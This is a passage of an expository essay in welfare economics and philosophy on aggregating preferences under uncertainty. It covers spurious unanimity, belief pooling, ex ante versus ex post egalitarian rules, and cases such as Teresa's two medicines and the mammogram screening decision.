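Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, describe the remaining options as a trilemma in which one must give up expected utility theory, the ex ante criterion or the ex post criterion. Someone who doesn't require the judge to be coherent can still add up people's expected utilities, using each person's own probabilities. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell later analysed a machine that serves several principals on this basis. With equal weights, such a machine would choose G, although G lowers the total by 5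 in both states.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Most writers on the theorem would rather give up the ex ante Pareto principle than the judge's coherence. They usually argue that the principle makes the judge defer to people about too much. The judge can only take Ann's utilities as given, since they aren't correct or incorrect, but she may have evidence that Ann's probabilities are wrong.

Mongin presented a more specific complaint at a conference in 1997, and it appeared in a journal almost twenty years later. In the example that he and Pivato use, a gamble pays Ann 20 in state 1 and −10 in state 2, and pays Bob −10 in state 1 and 20 in state 2. With the same probabilities as before, Ann expects 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−10) = 8, and Bob also expects 8. Both want the gamble, Ann because she thinks state 1 is likely and Bob because he thinks state 2 is. Mongin calls such an agreement spurious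 in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015).

Mongin's main illustration is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the old way of life to disappear, and they expect the bridge to bring in enough goods and visitors to end it. The rest want to keep the old way of life, and they expect only a little extra trade that will leave it intact. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as everyone agrees. Mongin thinks that their agreement gives it no reason to build the bridge, and no reason not to. The judge needs a reason for her ranking, not just a preference, and she may draw only on the people's own reasons, which conflict in this case.

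Mongin's gamble is a weaker example than the bridge. Ann's and Bob's payoffs add up to 10 in each state, so a utilitarian judge would accept it whatever probabilities she used. If Ann and Bob both thought the states equally likely, each would still expect 5. Prospect G is a much clearer case. Ann expects a gain from it only if she gives state 1 a probability above 5/9, and Bob only if he gives it less than 4/9, so no shared belief would make both of them want it. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, mentions a 2014 proposal by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler to respect only agreements that some shared belief could support. Mongin's gamble passes that test and G fails it, which seems right.

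Mongin extends his complaint to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" want the first effect and put up with the second, while "sentimentalists" do the reverse. Mongin says their agreement still carries no weight. This argument seems to dismiss ordinary trades too. If Ann swaps her apples for Bob's oranges, each wants what the other is glad to be rid of, and few people would call their agreement spurious. Mongin can answer that the swap is good because it makes both of them better off. He accepts this as a serious moral consideration, but as a principle about welfare rather than preferences. But the same principle also explains what is wrong with G without appealing to conflicting reasons, because nobody with a single set of probabilities could expect G to make both people better off.

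### Counting agreement only where beliefs agree

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler published the best-known repair in 2004. They apply the Pareto principle only to prospects that depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. Ann and Bob disagree about the probability of state 1, so the judge can ignore their agreement about G, but she must still respect their shared preferences among coin tosses because they agree about fair coins. If the judge and the people also satisfy Savage's axioms, her utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of the people's utilities, and her probability for each event is a weighted average of their probabilities, a method statisticians call linear pooling.

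This restriction preserves Harsanyi's conclusion when people disagree about facts, but it doesn't help the egalitarian who gives Ann and Bob the weaker drug. Both patients know the coin is fair and both expect more from the toss, so the restricted principle still ranks the toss higher.

Mongin and Pivato object that people can agree on a probability because each lacks information the other has. In their example, Ann and Bob start with the same probabilities for three states. Ann then privately learns that the true state is not state 3, and Bob privately learns that it is not state 1.

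| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting probabilities | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Ann's new probabilities | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob's new probabilities | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average of the new probabilities | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| What option A pays each of them | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| What option B pays each of them | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Ann and Bob both expect 96 from option A and 4 from option B. They agree that A will yield 100 with probability 0.96, so the restricted principle applies and the judge has to choose A. But their combined information rules out every state except state 2, in which A yields nothing and B yields 100, and this information is lost when their probabilities are averaged.

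A judge can sometimes infer such information from opinions alone. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. The judge then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who drew a white ball will think it is probably the only one and answer "odd". If both answer "odd", the judge can infer that both drew white, so the number is two, which is even. If they hear each other's answers, they can infer the same thing and will change their minds. Mongin conjectures that agreement about probabilities becomes a safe guide once people have exchanged opinions, and then their revised opinions, indefinitely. The objection therefore applies to agreement among people who haven't exchanged opinions, as is usual when a judge polls a large population.

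Linear pooling has another defect, which Dietrich illustrates with two gentlemen considering a duel. The first would win in state 1. The second would win in state 2, and also in state 3, where he has a better weapon. The first gentleman assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −5 to losing. The second, who is reckless, assigns 1 to winning and 0 to losing. The group's utility is the average of theirs, so a win for the first is worth 0.5 and a win for the second is worth −2. Not fighting is worth 0 to everyone. Then both men learn that the second has no better weapon, which rules out state 3.

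| | Probabilities before | Duel is worth | Probabilities after | Duel is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06, 0 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| Group, linear pooling | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28, 0 | −0.19 |
| Group, geometric pooling | 0.51, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.01 |

If the group updated its earlier probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10 on the news as a rational person would, they would become 0.83 and 0.17, and the duel would be worth about 0.08. Linear pooling of the men's new probabilities gives 0.72 and 0.28 instead, so the group rejects a duel that its earlier beliefs and the news together support.

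Geometric pooling avoids this. For two people with equal weights, it multiplies their probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Ruling out a state doesn't change the ratios among the others, so the group gets the same answer whether it pools first or updates first. Dietrich proves that, with at least three states, this is essentially the only way for a group to maximise expected utility and update rationally. The proof also assumes that the group's preferences vary continuously with its members' preferences and satisfy a very weak Pareto principle, which applies only when people agree about the probability of everything. The group's utilities are still a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

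He makes the principle so weak because agreement about one event can depend on disagreement about others. Some people may expect Brexit to harm the British economy because they think the government's advisers predicted harm and were right. Others may expect harm because they think the advisers denied it would happen and were wrong.

Geometric pooling also gets the three-state example right. Ann's zero rules out state 3 and Bob's zero rules out state 1, which leaves state 2 with a probability of 1. But this works only if the judge asks about all three states. If she asks just whether option A will pay, Ann and Bob both say 0.96, and the geometric mean is also 0.96. Dietrich acknowledges that linear pooling is less sensitive to how finely the judge divides the states, but adds that people's own probabilities tend to shift when they think in finer detail. Geometric pooling also lets one person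 who gives the true state a probability of zero rule it out for everybody.

A more modest approach does not restrict the judge's probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that combining beliefs is a problem about knowledge, that weighing interests is a problem of ethics, and that there is no reason for the same theorem to solve both. Mongin and Pivato's 2016 paper already separates the two problems. It distinguishes a source of uncertainty about which everyone has the same beliefs, such as a coin toss, from a source about which people may disagree, and applies the Pareto principle only after the second is resolved.

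Pivato and Tchouante (2024) identify events to which people give nearly the same probability even when their beliefs differ. Suppose the uncertain quantity is next year's rainfall, written as a number between 0 and 1. Ann and Bob may disagree about whether it will be high or low, but both should give a probability of about one tenth to the event that its eighth decimal digit is 0. Their probabilities get closer for later digits, provided their beliefs are spread smoothly over the possible values. The judge has to respect people's preferences only among bets on events like these, and only by not reversing them. Even so, her utilities must be a weighted sum of theirs. The result also covers people who can't settle on a single probability for each event, and the judge can apply the principle without knowing what anyone believes. But she could also satisfy it while ignoring everything Ann and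 Bob believe about whether a treatment works.

### Reserving judgment

In a model due to Truman Bewley, a person's beliefs are a range of probabilities, and she considers one option at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every probability in her range. If neither option passes this test, she reserves judgment. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed in 2016 that if the judge may also reserve judgment, she can respect the Pareto principle and give everyone some weight, as long as people's ranges have at least one probability in common. If Ann's range for state 1 runs from 0.5 to 0.7 and Bob's from 0.4 to 0.6, the judge can use any part of the overlap from 0.5 to 0.6.

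Nakamura shows that this result is fragile. In his model, people find some probabilities more plausible than others, and an overlap is enough only if it includes a probability that everyone finds most plausible. If Ann finds 0.55 most plausible and Bob finds 0.54 most plausible, the judge must ignore either Ann or Bob, however similar their beliefs are otherwise.

The Pareto principle also doesn't account for people who reserve judgment, although their hesitation may be informative. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) therefore considers a mirror principle, which says that if nobody thinks one option is at least as good as another, the judge shouldn't think so either. In the paper's example, two politicians both give state 1 a probability range of 0.2 to 0.8. A reform would give one of them 30 in state 1 and −70 in state 2, and the other the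 reverse. The status quo gives both 0. Neither politician can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because for each of them, at one end of the range, the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10. By the mirror principle, the judge can't say so either, even though the reform lowers the total by 40 in both states.

This is spurious unanimity between people with identical beliefs, since each relies on a different part of their shared range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the judge can satisfy the mirror principle and give weight to everyone's tastes only if all of them hold the same single probability for every event. They then restrict the principle to cases where tastes don't conflict. The restricted principle is consistent and limits how freely the judge can discard people's beliefs. For any choice of one probability from each person's range, the judge's range must contain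 some weighted average of the chosen probabilities.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) applies the mirror principle to people who know the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes, so each has several possible utility functions. In this setting, the unrestricted principle is consistent. For every way of picking one utility function per person, one of the judge's own utility functions must be a weighted sum of those picked.

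### Descriptions of outcomes and people

Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse defended the ex ante principle in 2003 by attacking the alternative. An ex post judge defers to people about final outcomes and uses her own probabilities for everything before that. But no outcome is really final. "The treatment works" may sound like an outcome, but how good it is for Ann depends on side effects, on her job and on much else that nobody knows yet, so under a finer description it is another prospect. Mongin and Pivato report that Hild and his co-authors constructed a case in which an ex post judge keeps changing her mind as she refines the description. Prospect G can be extended to do the same, with a judge who adds up utilities:

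1. The judge treats "the hospital adopts G" as a single outcome. Ann and Bob each value it at 2, so the total is 4 and she accepts it.
2. She divides it into states 1 and 2. The total is −5 in each, so she rejects it.
3. She divides state 1 into two cases. Given state 1, Ann thinks their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and Bob thinks they are 0.4 and 0.6. Ann gets 0 in the first case and 50 in the second, while Bob gets 5 and −45. Ann still expects 20 in state 1 and Bob still expects −25, but the total is now 5 in both cases. Similar numbers do the same for state 2, so she accepts G again.

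Nobody learns anything between these steps. Ann and Bob each expect 2 throughout, so a judge who defers to their expectations never changes her mind. Mongin found the criticism powerful, and he and Pivato write that if the ex ante principle prevails, it will be because there is no genuine ex post alternative.

The judge changes her mind only because Ann and Bob find something new to disagree about at each step. If she reaches a description so detailed that they agree about everything it leaves open, and she shares their view, then refining it further won't change her mind. She may not be able to tell when she has reached it, so the criticism shows that an ex post judge has to choose a description and defend it, but not that she should defer to Ann and Bob. The ex ante verdict on G is stable because it doesn't depend on whether their two beliefs could both be true.

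The ex ante principle also has a problem with descriptions, but of people instead of outcomes. The philosopher Anna Mahtani raises it in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*. She calculates everyone's prospects using the decision-maker's probabilities. This avoids Mongin's theorem because it uses only one set of probabilities, but the principle then protects people's prospects as the decision-maker sees them, not their own preferences.

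In her example, a doctor has one dose and two patients, Alice and Belinda. The receptionist tells the doctor that Ms Smith has arrived and that Ms Jones will be late. The doctor doesn't know which surname belongs to which patient and thinks both possibilities are equally likely. She can give the whole dose to whoever came first, which is worth 10 to that patient, or split it, which is worth 4 to each.

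| Policy | Alice expects | Belinda expects | Ms Smith expects | Ms Jones expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat whoever came first | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the two patients are identified by first name, both expect more if the doctor treats whoever came first, but if they are identified by surname, one of them expects less. They are the same two women either way, so the principle gives no definite answer until someone says which names to use.

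Excluding odd descriptions doesn't solve the problem, because all four names are ordinary. The example isn't unusual either. If a coin has landed out of sight, the doctor can speak of "the person who is Alice if it landed heads and Belinda if it landed tails" and then give that person a proper name. Mahtani argues that choosing one set of names as the right one would itself be a moral decision, and the principle was supposed to work without one.

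She considers two ways to complete it. One could say that an option is better for everyone if it is better under *some* way of naming them. This turns the principle into utilitarianism in nearly all cases. With an unseen coin, "the person who is Ann if heads and Bob if tails" expects 0.5 if Ann gets the full dose and 0.4 if both patients get the weaker drug, and so does "the person who is Bob if heads and Ann if tails". Giving Ann the full dose would then count as better for everyone, although everybody knows that Bob gets nothing.

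Mahtani prefers to count an option as better for everyone only if it is better under *every* way of naming them. The ex ante Pareto principle then no longer ranks the coin toss above the weaker drug, because "the patient who loses the toss" expects 0 from the toss and 0.4 from the drug. The main objection to an egalitarian who evaluates ex post and hands out the weaker drug has been that she violates this principle, and under Mahtani's version she would not. But the principle also becomes much weaker, because it can't recommend any policy that is sure to leave somebody worse off than the alternative would, even if nobody knows who it will be and everyone's chances, under their usual names, are excellent.

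## Equal chances or equal outcomes: rules proposed since 1981

The ex ante Pareto principle can conflict with a coherent judge's preferences even when Ann, Bob and the judge share the same probabilities. A judge who cares about equality has to decide whether she wants people's chances or their outcomes to be equal. Economists have proposed several rules for this case since the early 1980s, and each violates at least one principle that looked hard to give up.

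### The timing effect

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied groups that use a fixed rule to choose one of the available allocations. Such a group can choose before or after the uncertainty resolves, and the result may depend on the timing.

Suppose a clinic has one hour of a therapist's time to divide between Ann and Bob, and a fair coin decides which therapist comes. If the coin lands heads, the therapist suits Ann better, and a full hour is worth 2 to her and 1 to Bob. If it lands tails, the therapist suits Bob better, and these values are reversed. The benefit to each person is proportional to the time they get.

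- A utilitarian group gives Ann the whole hour on heads and Bob the whole hour on tails. It does so whether it plans ahead or waits, and each patient expects 1.
- An egalitarian group that waits divides each hour so that Ann and Bob benefit equally. Whoever suits the therapist gets a third of the hour, and both end up with ⅔.
- An egalitarian group that plans ahead can equalise expectations instead. It adopts the utilitarian plan, and each patient expects 1.

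Myerson's first theorem concerns rules that satisfy a linearity condition, under which settling early gives each person exactly the average of what waiting would give. If such a rule also never wastes a chance to make everyone better off, it must be utilitarian. Utilitarian rules meet the linearity condition because the plan with the largest expected total also has the largest total in each state, so the group loses nothing by treating the states separately. Under other rules, Ann's gain on heads can make up for her loss on tails, but only if the group considers both states together.

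The second theorem replaces linearity with a weaker concavity condition, under which nobody is worse off if the group decides early. With an independence condition added, only utilitarian and egalitarian rules remain. Egalitarian rules pass because the average of two equal divisions is also an equal division, so a group that decides early can always do at least as well as one that waits. The geometric mean fails because deciding early can leave someone worse off. Suppose that on heads the group has 2 units to divide, while on tails Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 1 whatever the group does. If they wait, they split the 2 units evenly, and Ann expects 2.5 and Bob 1. If they decide early, the rule gives Bob both units to offset Ann's luck on tails, and Ann expects 2 and Bob 1.5. Ann would therefore rather wait, and Bob would rather decide early.

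A group that waits has to apply its idea of equality within each state. A judge who evaluates ex post does the same without waiting, so people easily confuse the timing of a decision with the order of a calculation. In a passage quoted in *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004), Myerson linked the effect to a familiar moral debate about whether to judge a society by its actual distribution of income or by its "distribution of economic opportunities".

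### Two conflicts between chances and outcomes

Most egalitarian rules in applied work apply a concave function f, such as the square root, to each person's utility and add up the results. The two orders of evaluation are then

ex ante: f(E[u₁]) + f(E[u₂]) + … + f(E[uₙ])

ex post: E[f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)]

Mongin and Pivato work through two cases in which the orders give opposite rankings, the first of them from Adler and Sanchirico.

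| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected | Square roots, ex ante | Square roots, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| Toss-up | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Wide gap | 9, 81 | 81, 9 | 45, 45 | 13.42 | 12 |
| Narrower gap | 25, 64 | 64, 25 | 44.5, 44.5 | 13.34 | 13 |

In the first pair, the total is 4 in every case, so the options differ only in distribution and a utilitarian is indifferent between them. The toss-up gives Ann and Bob equal expectations, but it always leaves them further apart than the fixed shares do. The Pareto principle doesn't rank the two options, because Ann prefers the fixed shares and Bob prefers the toss-up.

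In the second pair, Ann and Bob each expect 45 from the wide gap and 44.5 from the narrower one. Both therefore prefer the wide gap, and the Pareto principle favours it. Yet the narrower gap scores 13 against 12 whether the coin lands heads or tails. This is a better case for ex post evaluation than the weaker drug was. With the drug, Ann and Bob each had to give up a fifth of what they expected in order to avoid the toss. Here each gives up about one per cent, and whoever ends up worse off has 25 instead of 9.

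Fleurbaey gives a similar example on a larger scale. Suppose climate change will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones, or do the reverse, and either way the distribution of well-being will be much worse than it would have been without the change. If nobody's expected utility falls, someone who evaluates ex ante has to call the change harmless while being certain that it will be a catastrophe.

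The order of evaluation also affects public budgets. Mongin and Pivato report Adler and Sanchirico's observation that ex post evaluation usually justifies spending more on pandemics, terrorism and natural disasters, which put everyone at slight risk and then harm a few people severely. For example, suppose 100 people each have a utility of 1, and a hazard will reduce one of them, nobody knows which, to 0. The hazard lowers each person's expected utility by 0.01, so ex ante evaluation justifies giving up at most 0.01 each to prevent it. Under the square-root rule applied ex post, the hazard leaves a score of 99. If everyone instead gives up c to prevent it, the score is 100√(1 − c), which is at least 99 as long as c is no more than 0.0199, almost twice the ex ante limit.

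### Four rules for the last dose

The gamble between two doses and none that illustrated Harsanyi's theorem is also useful for comparing the newer rules. Suppose it is now an untested batch of the full-strength drug, large enough for both patients, with an even chance of working. Ann and Bob each expect as much from the batch as from the toss, but the batch always leaves them equal. The same option appears in the example that motivated the min-of-means rule, described below.

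#### A quadratic rule

Epstein and Segal wanted a rule that rewards fair chances. They keep the Pareto principle and replace the independence axiom with two other requirements. The first, *mixture symmetry*, is weaker than independence. If two options are equally good, then a lottery that gives the first a probability of ⅓ is as good as one that gives it ⅔. The second, *randomisation preference*, contradicts independence. If two options are equally good but some people prefer one and some prefer the other, tossing a coin between them is strictly better than either. With a continuity condition, these imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple version for two people who count equally is

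W = λ(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are Ann's and Bob's expected utilities and λ is at least 0 and less than 1. If λ were 1, this would be the square of the total, which ranks options as a utilitarian does. With λ = ½, the formula is three times the square of the average expectation, minus the variance of the expectations, so the judge cares about the average and about how far people's chances are spread around it.

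Mixture symmetry leads to a quadratic because lotteries between two options lie on a straight line, and a quadratic function along a line is a parabola, which is symmetric about the middle if its two ends are at the same height. With λ = ½, a coin that gives Ann the dose with probability p scores ½ + p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.75 for a fair coin. The square-root rule doesn't have this symmetry. Applied ex ante, it scores both treating Ann alone and leaving both patients at 0.25 as 1, but a mixture of the two scores 1.09 with a ¼ chance of treating Ann alone and 1.15 with a ¾ chance.

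Epstein and Segal reject, and have to reject, an extension of mixture symmetry to three options, under which swapping the probabilities of any two would leave a lottery equally good. Suppose the first option is treating Ann, and the second and third are both treating Bob. Swapping the first two probabilities can then change Ann's chance of the dose to almost anything. The judge would have to call all these lotteries equally good, so a coin toss would be no better than giving the dose to one of them outright.

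#### The smallest weighted average

An ex ante rule of this kind still can't distinguish the toss from the untested batch. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out to reward equal chances and equal outcomes together. In *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997), they introduced *min-of-means* rules. The judge starts with several sets of weights. Each set divides a total weight of 1 among all the combinations of person and state. She computes an option's weighted average under every set and keeps the smallest:

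W = the minimum, over all sets of weights w, of Σ w(i, s) · u(i, s)

Here u(i, s) is person i's utility in state s. Mongin and Pivato illustrate the rule with four sets of weights.

| Weights | Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, heads | Bob, tails | Toss | Give to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Second set | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Third set | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
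| Fourth set | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The toss scores 0.4 and the gift 0.3. Heads has a total weight of ½ in every set, so the untested batch scores 0.5. This gives the intended ranking of batch first, toss second and gift third. But Mongin and Pivato find it unclear how to choose a rule from such a wide class, or what the weights mean. With these weights the toss also ties with the weaker drug, and nothing about the two options explains why they should be equally good.

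#### A weighted compromise

Gajdos and Maurin doubted that a judge has to take a minimum over sets of weights at all. They start from a requirement about agreement. If one option is at least as good as another in every state, and every person's own prospect under it is at least as good, then it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better in some state or for some person, it is strictly better overall. With some standard conditions, it follows that an option's value must lie strictly between its ex ante value and its ex post value whenever the two differ. The simplest such rule is

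V = γ · W(E[u]) + (1 − γ) · E[W(u)]

with γ between 0 and 1. In general the weight can vary from option to option. A further requirement, which treats ex ante and ex post considerations symmetrically, fixes it at ½.

Gajdos and Maurin leave W general. One choice is the Gini rule, which Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler had already used in a compromise of this form. For two people, it gives a weight of ¾ to the worse-off and ¼ to the better-off. Gajdos and Maurin use the example of a government deciding whether to open its economy to trade. Without trade, monthly wages are $1,000 in both of two equal sectors. With trade, wages stay at $1,000 in one sector and become either $1,500 or $600 in the other. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the Gini score with trade is 1,012.5 ex ante and 912.5 ex post, against 1,000 without trade. The compromise therefore favours trade only if γ is above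 7/8.

The strict half of the agreement requirement already contains most of the theorem's conclusion, so the theorem gives less support than it seems to for the claim that reasonable people must compromise. Under the Gini rule, a drug that leaves both patients at 0.25 for certain is as good as the toss in each state. Both patients expect more from the toss, so the requirement makes the toss strictly better. This rules out a pure ex post evaluator, who would call it a tie. The requirement rules out a pure ex ante evaluator in the same way if the alternative to the toss is a drug that brings both patients to 0.5 for certain. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter, or only chances, has no reason to accept the strict half.

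#### The equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey rejects such compromises because he thinks they combine the faults of both sides. He also finds fault with the usual ex post rule. Under the sum of square roots, applied ex post, the untested batch scores 1 and the weaker drug 1.26. The judge would therefore hand out the weaker drug, although both patients expect more from the batch and neither option can produce inequality. The square root was meant to express a concern about distribution, but here it makes the judge more cautious on the patients' behalf than they would be themselves.

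Fleurbaey's solution uses the *equally distributed equivalent*, an idea from the measurement of income inequality. It is the level of utility that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everybody had it. With square roots and two people, it is

e(u₁, u₂) = ((√u₁ + √u₂) / 2)²

so a state with one patient at 1 and the other at 0 is as good as one with both at 0.25. The rule ranks options by E[e(u)], the expectation of this level. In a paper whose final version appeared in 2010, he derives it from state dominance and two weak forms of the Pareto principle. One applies when there is no risk, and the other applies when everyone faces exactly the same risk. The proof has two steps, which the toss can illustrate:

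1. In each state, replace the actual utilities with their equally distributed equivalent. The toss becomes an option that leaves both patients at 0.25 on heads and at 0.25 on tails. By state dominance, this changes nothing.
2. Everyone now has the same prospect. By the Pareto principle for equal risks, the judge must rank such options by the expectation that everyone shares, which is 0.25.

The next table applies all four rules to the hospital's options. It uses λ = ½ for the quadratic rule, the four sets of weights above, the Gini rule with γ = ½, and square roots for the last rule. Scores are comparable only within a row.

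| Rule | Toss | Give to Ann | Weaker drug | Untested batch | Principle it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.75 | State dominance |
| Min-of-means | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | State dominance and ex ante Pareto |
| Weighted compromise | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | State dominance and ex ante Pareto |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Ex ante Pareto |

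No value of γ lets the compromise satisfy both state dominance and the Pareto principle. The toss scores 0.25 + 0.25γ. For any positive γ, this is above the gift's 0.25, which violates state dominance. For any γ less than 1, it is below 0.5, so a drug that brings both patients to slightly less than 0.5 for certain can rank above the toss, which violates the Pareto principle.

Some people would object to Fleurbaey's high score for the batch because it risks leaving both patients with nothing. He replies that aversion to a common catastrophe is appealing mainly when we imagine that the catastrophe would also prevent future generations from existing. If the judge has already counted everyone, including future people, there is no such additional loss to consider.

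### The person whom the risk doesn't touch

When it uses square roots, Fleurbaey's rule respects people's expectations only if outcomes are equal in every state or there is no risk. Suppose Ann is at 1 whatever happens. Bob can stay at 0.5 or take a treatment that leaves him at 0.1 or 1 with equal probability. The treatment raises Bob's expected outcome to 0.55 and doesn't affect Ann, but the rule scores it at 0.717, below the 0.729 it gives the status quo. Fleurbaey shows that Gini rules, applied ex post, avoid this conflict as long as the gamble never changes who is ahead of whom. In this example, the Gini score is 0.66 with the treatment and 0.625 without it.

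When the ranks do change, no rule of this kind can avoid the problem. Fleurbaey proves it with an argument that needs only small numbers:

1. Ann and Bob are both at 2. Ann is offered a gamble that would put her at 4.01 on heads and 0.01 on tails. Bob stays at 2. Only Ann is affected and she expects 2.01, so it seems better to let her gamble.
2. It is also better to leave both at 2 than to put both at 2.99 on heads and 0.99 on tails, since each would expect only 1.99.
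3. So Ann's gamble is better than the shared one.
4. But on heads the shared gamble gives both 2.99, where Ann's would give 4.01 and 2. On tails it gives both 0.99, where Ann's would give 0.01 and 2. A judge with even a moderate concern for equality prefers the shared gamble in both states, and by state dominance she must prefer it overall.

A judge who cares less about equality faces the same problem with smaller numbers. She must give up either state dominance or the principle that people unaffected by a risk are irrelevant to whether someone else should take it. Fleurbaey shows that a judge who keeps both must rank options by a weighted sum of expected utilities. This is a stronger version of Harsanyi's theorem because it assumes much less.

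Real populations include everyone who has already died, and present risks cannot affect them. An egalitarian who follows Fleurbaey's rule may therefore need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before she can decide whether Ann should have an operation. She could count only people who are alive now or will live later, but her ranking would then change as people died, which Fleurbaey calls "a deep rationality failure". He considers this a more serious challenge than the loss of the full Pareto principle, and he seems right. A judge who overrides the Pareto principle in the case of the toss can at least cite the fact that one patient is sure to lose. When only Ann takes a risk, nobody is sure to lose, and the judge stops her because of how she might compare with someone who gains nothing from the decision.

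### Deciding as one would with full information

Ex post egalitarians still have to explain why they may choose an option that is worse in expectation for everybody. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) begins with the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision on whether to recommend routine mammograms for all women aged 40 to 49. Screening detects some cancers early, but it also causes physical and psychological harm, partly through follow-up tests. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits, and it recommended against routine screening. Its decision followed the ex ante Pareto principle, but it also meant more early deaths among women with undiagnosed cancer, who would end up among the worst off.

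Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who are about to go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can treat both boys with one of two medicines. The first leaves each boy with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second leaves one boy with perfect sight (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each boy is equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine therefore gives each boy an expected utility of 0.825.

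Teresa cares about the worse-off. She would choose the first medicine if she knew that the second would cure Adam and leave Bill at 0.65, and also if she knew that the second would cure Bill. She therefore knows that she would choose the first with full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that she should choose it now, without that information.

This is a form of state dominance, and the argument resembles Fleurbaey's appeal to an adviser who knows the true state. It doesn't count against the Pareto principle in cases where Teresa can't work out what she would do with full information. If only Adam were at risk, for example, she would choose the second medicine in one state and the first in the other. The same is true if both boys are sure to have the same luck.

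It also needs a strong concern for equality. With the utilities taken at face value, the sum of square roots is 1.79 for two boys at 0.8 and 1.81 for one at 1 and one at 0.65, so the square-root rule favours the second medicine. The geometric mean also favours it, narrowly. The Gini rule favours the first medicine, 0.8 to 0.74. Readers who think perfect sight for one boy is worth leaving the other at 0.65 instead of 0.8 will find no conflict here, although they would with other numbers.

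Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that Teresa can't justify the gamble just by saying that each boy would accept it. If each had a guardian who thought only of his interests, both guardians would ask for the second medicine, and Teresa could tell each boy that she had done the best she could for him with what she knew. But suppose Teresa knows that the second medicine will cure Adam and not Bill, while the guardians still think that either boy might be cured. Both guardians would still ask for it, but Teresa couldn't justify it to Bill by pointing to his guardian's consent, because his guardian consented out of ignorance. Nor could she if she were equally ignorant but could find out with no downside. She should care about what informed guardians would say, and she already knows that one would ask for the second medicine and the other for the first.

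These comparisons weaken the appeal to consent but don't quite refute it. In both, someone wrongs Bill by ignoring available information. In the original case, nobody can find out who will lose, and people often consent to risks under such ignorance without their consent being thought worthless. A patient who agrees to an operation, for example, doesn't know whether it will harm her. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can answer that the operation involves no trade-off between people, whereas Teresa's choice does, and that Teresa already has all the information that matters to an impartial judge. She knows that one boy will be at 1 and the other at 0.65, but not which boy will be which.

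Even if Adam and Bill were adults who asked for the gamble themselves, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respect for autonomy would require Teresa to agree. First, deferring to people's uninformed wishes may not promote their autonomy. Second, autonomy covers only the choices that people have a right to make, and the medicines belong to Teresa. The second reason would not apply if Adam and Bill had bought the medicines together. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that someone both men had hired to act in their expected interest might have good reason to do what they want.

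That concession matters in the mammogram case, because doctors do act for their patients. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that doctors shouldn't advise a woman to have a test from which she can expect more harm than good. But they argue that the Task Force, as a public body, also has a duty of distributive justice. It could consider moving money from services that benefit every woman a little to better equipment and training, until a woman could no longer expect more harm than good from screening. Every woman might still expect slightly less benefit from the whole package than from no screening, but the package could prevent many early deaths. The argument therefore gives a public body a reason to look for an option it would never consider if it only maximised each woman's expectations, though it doesn't show that the actual recommendation was wrong.

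### Counting fair chances in the outcome

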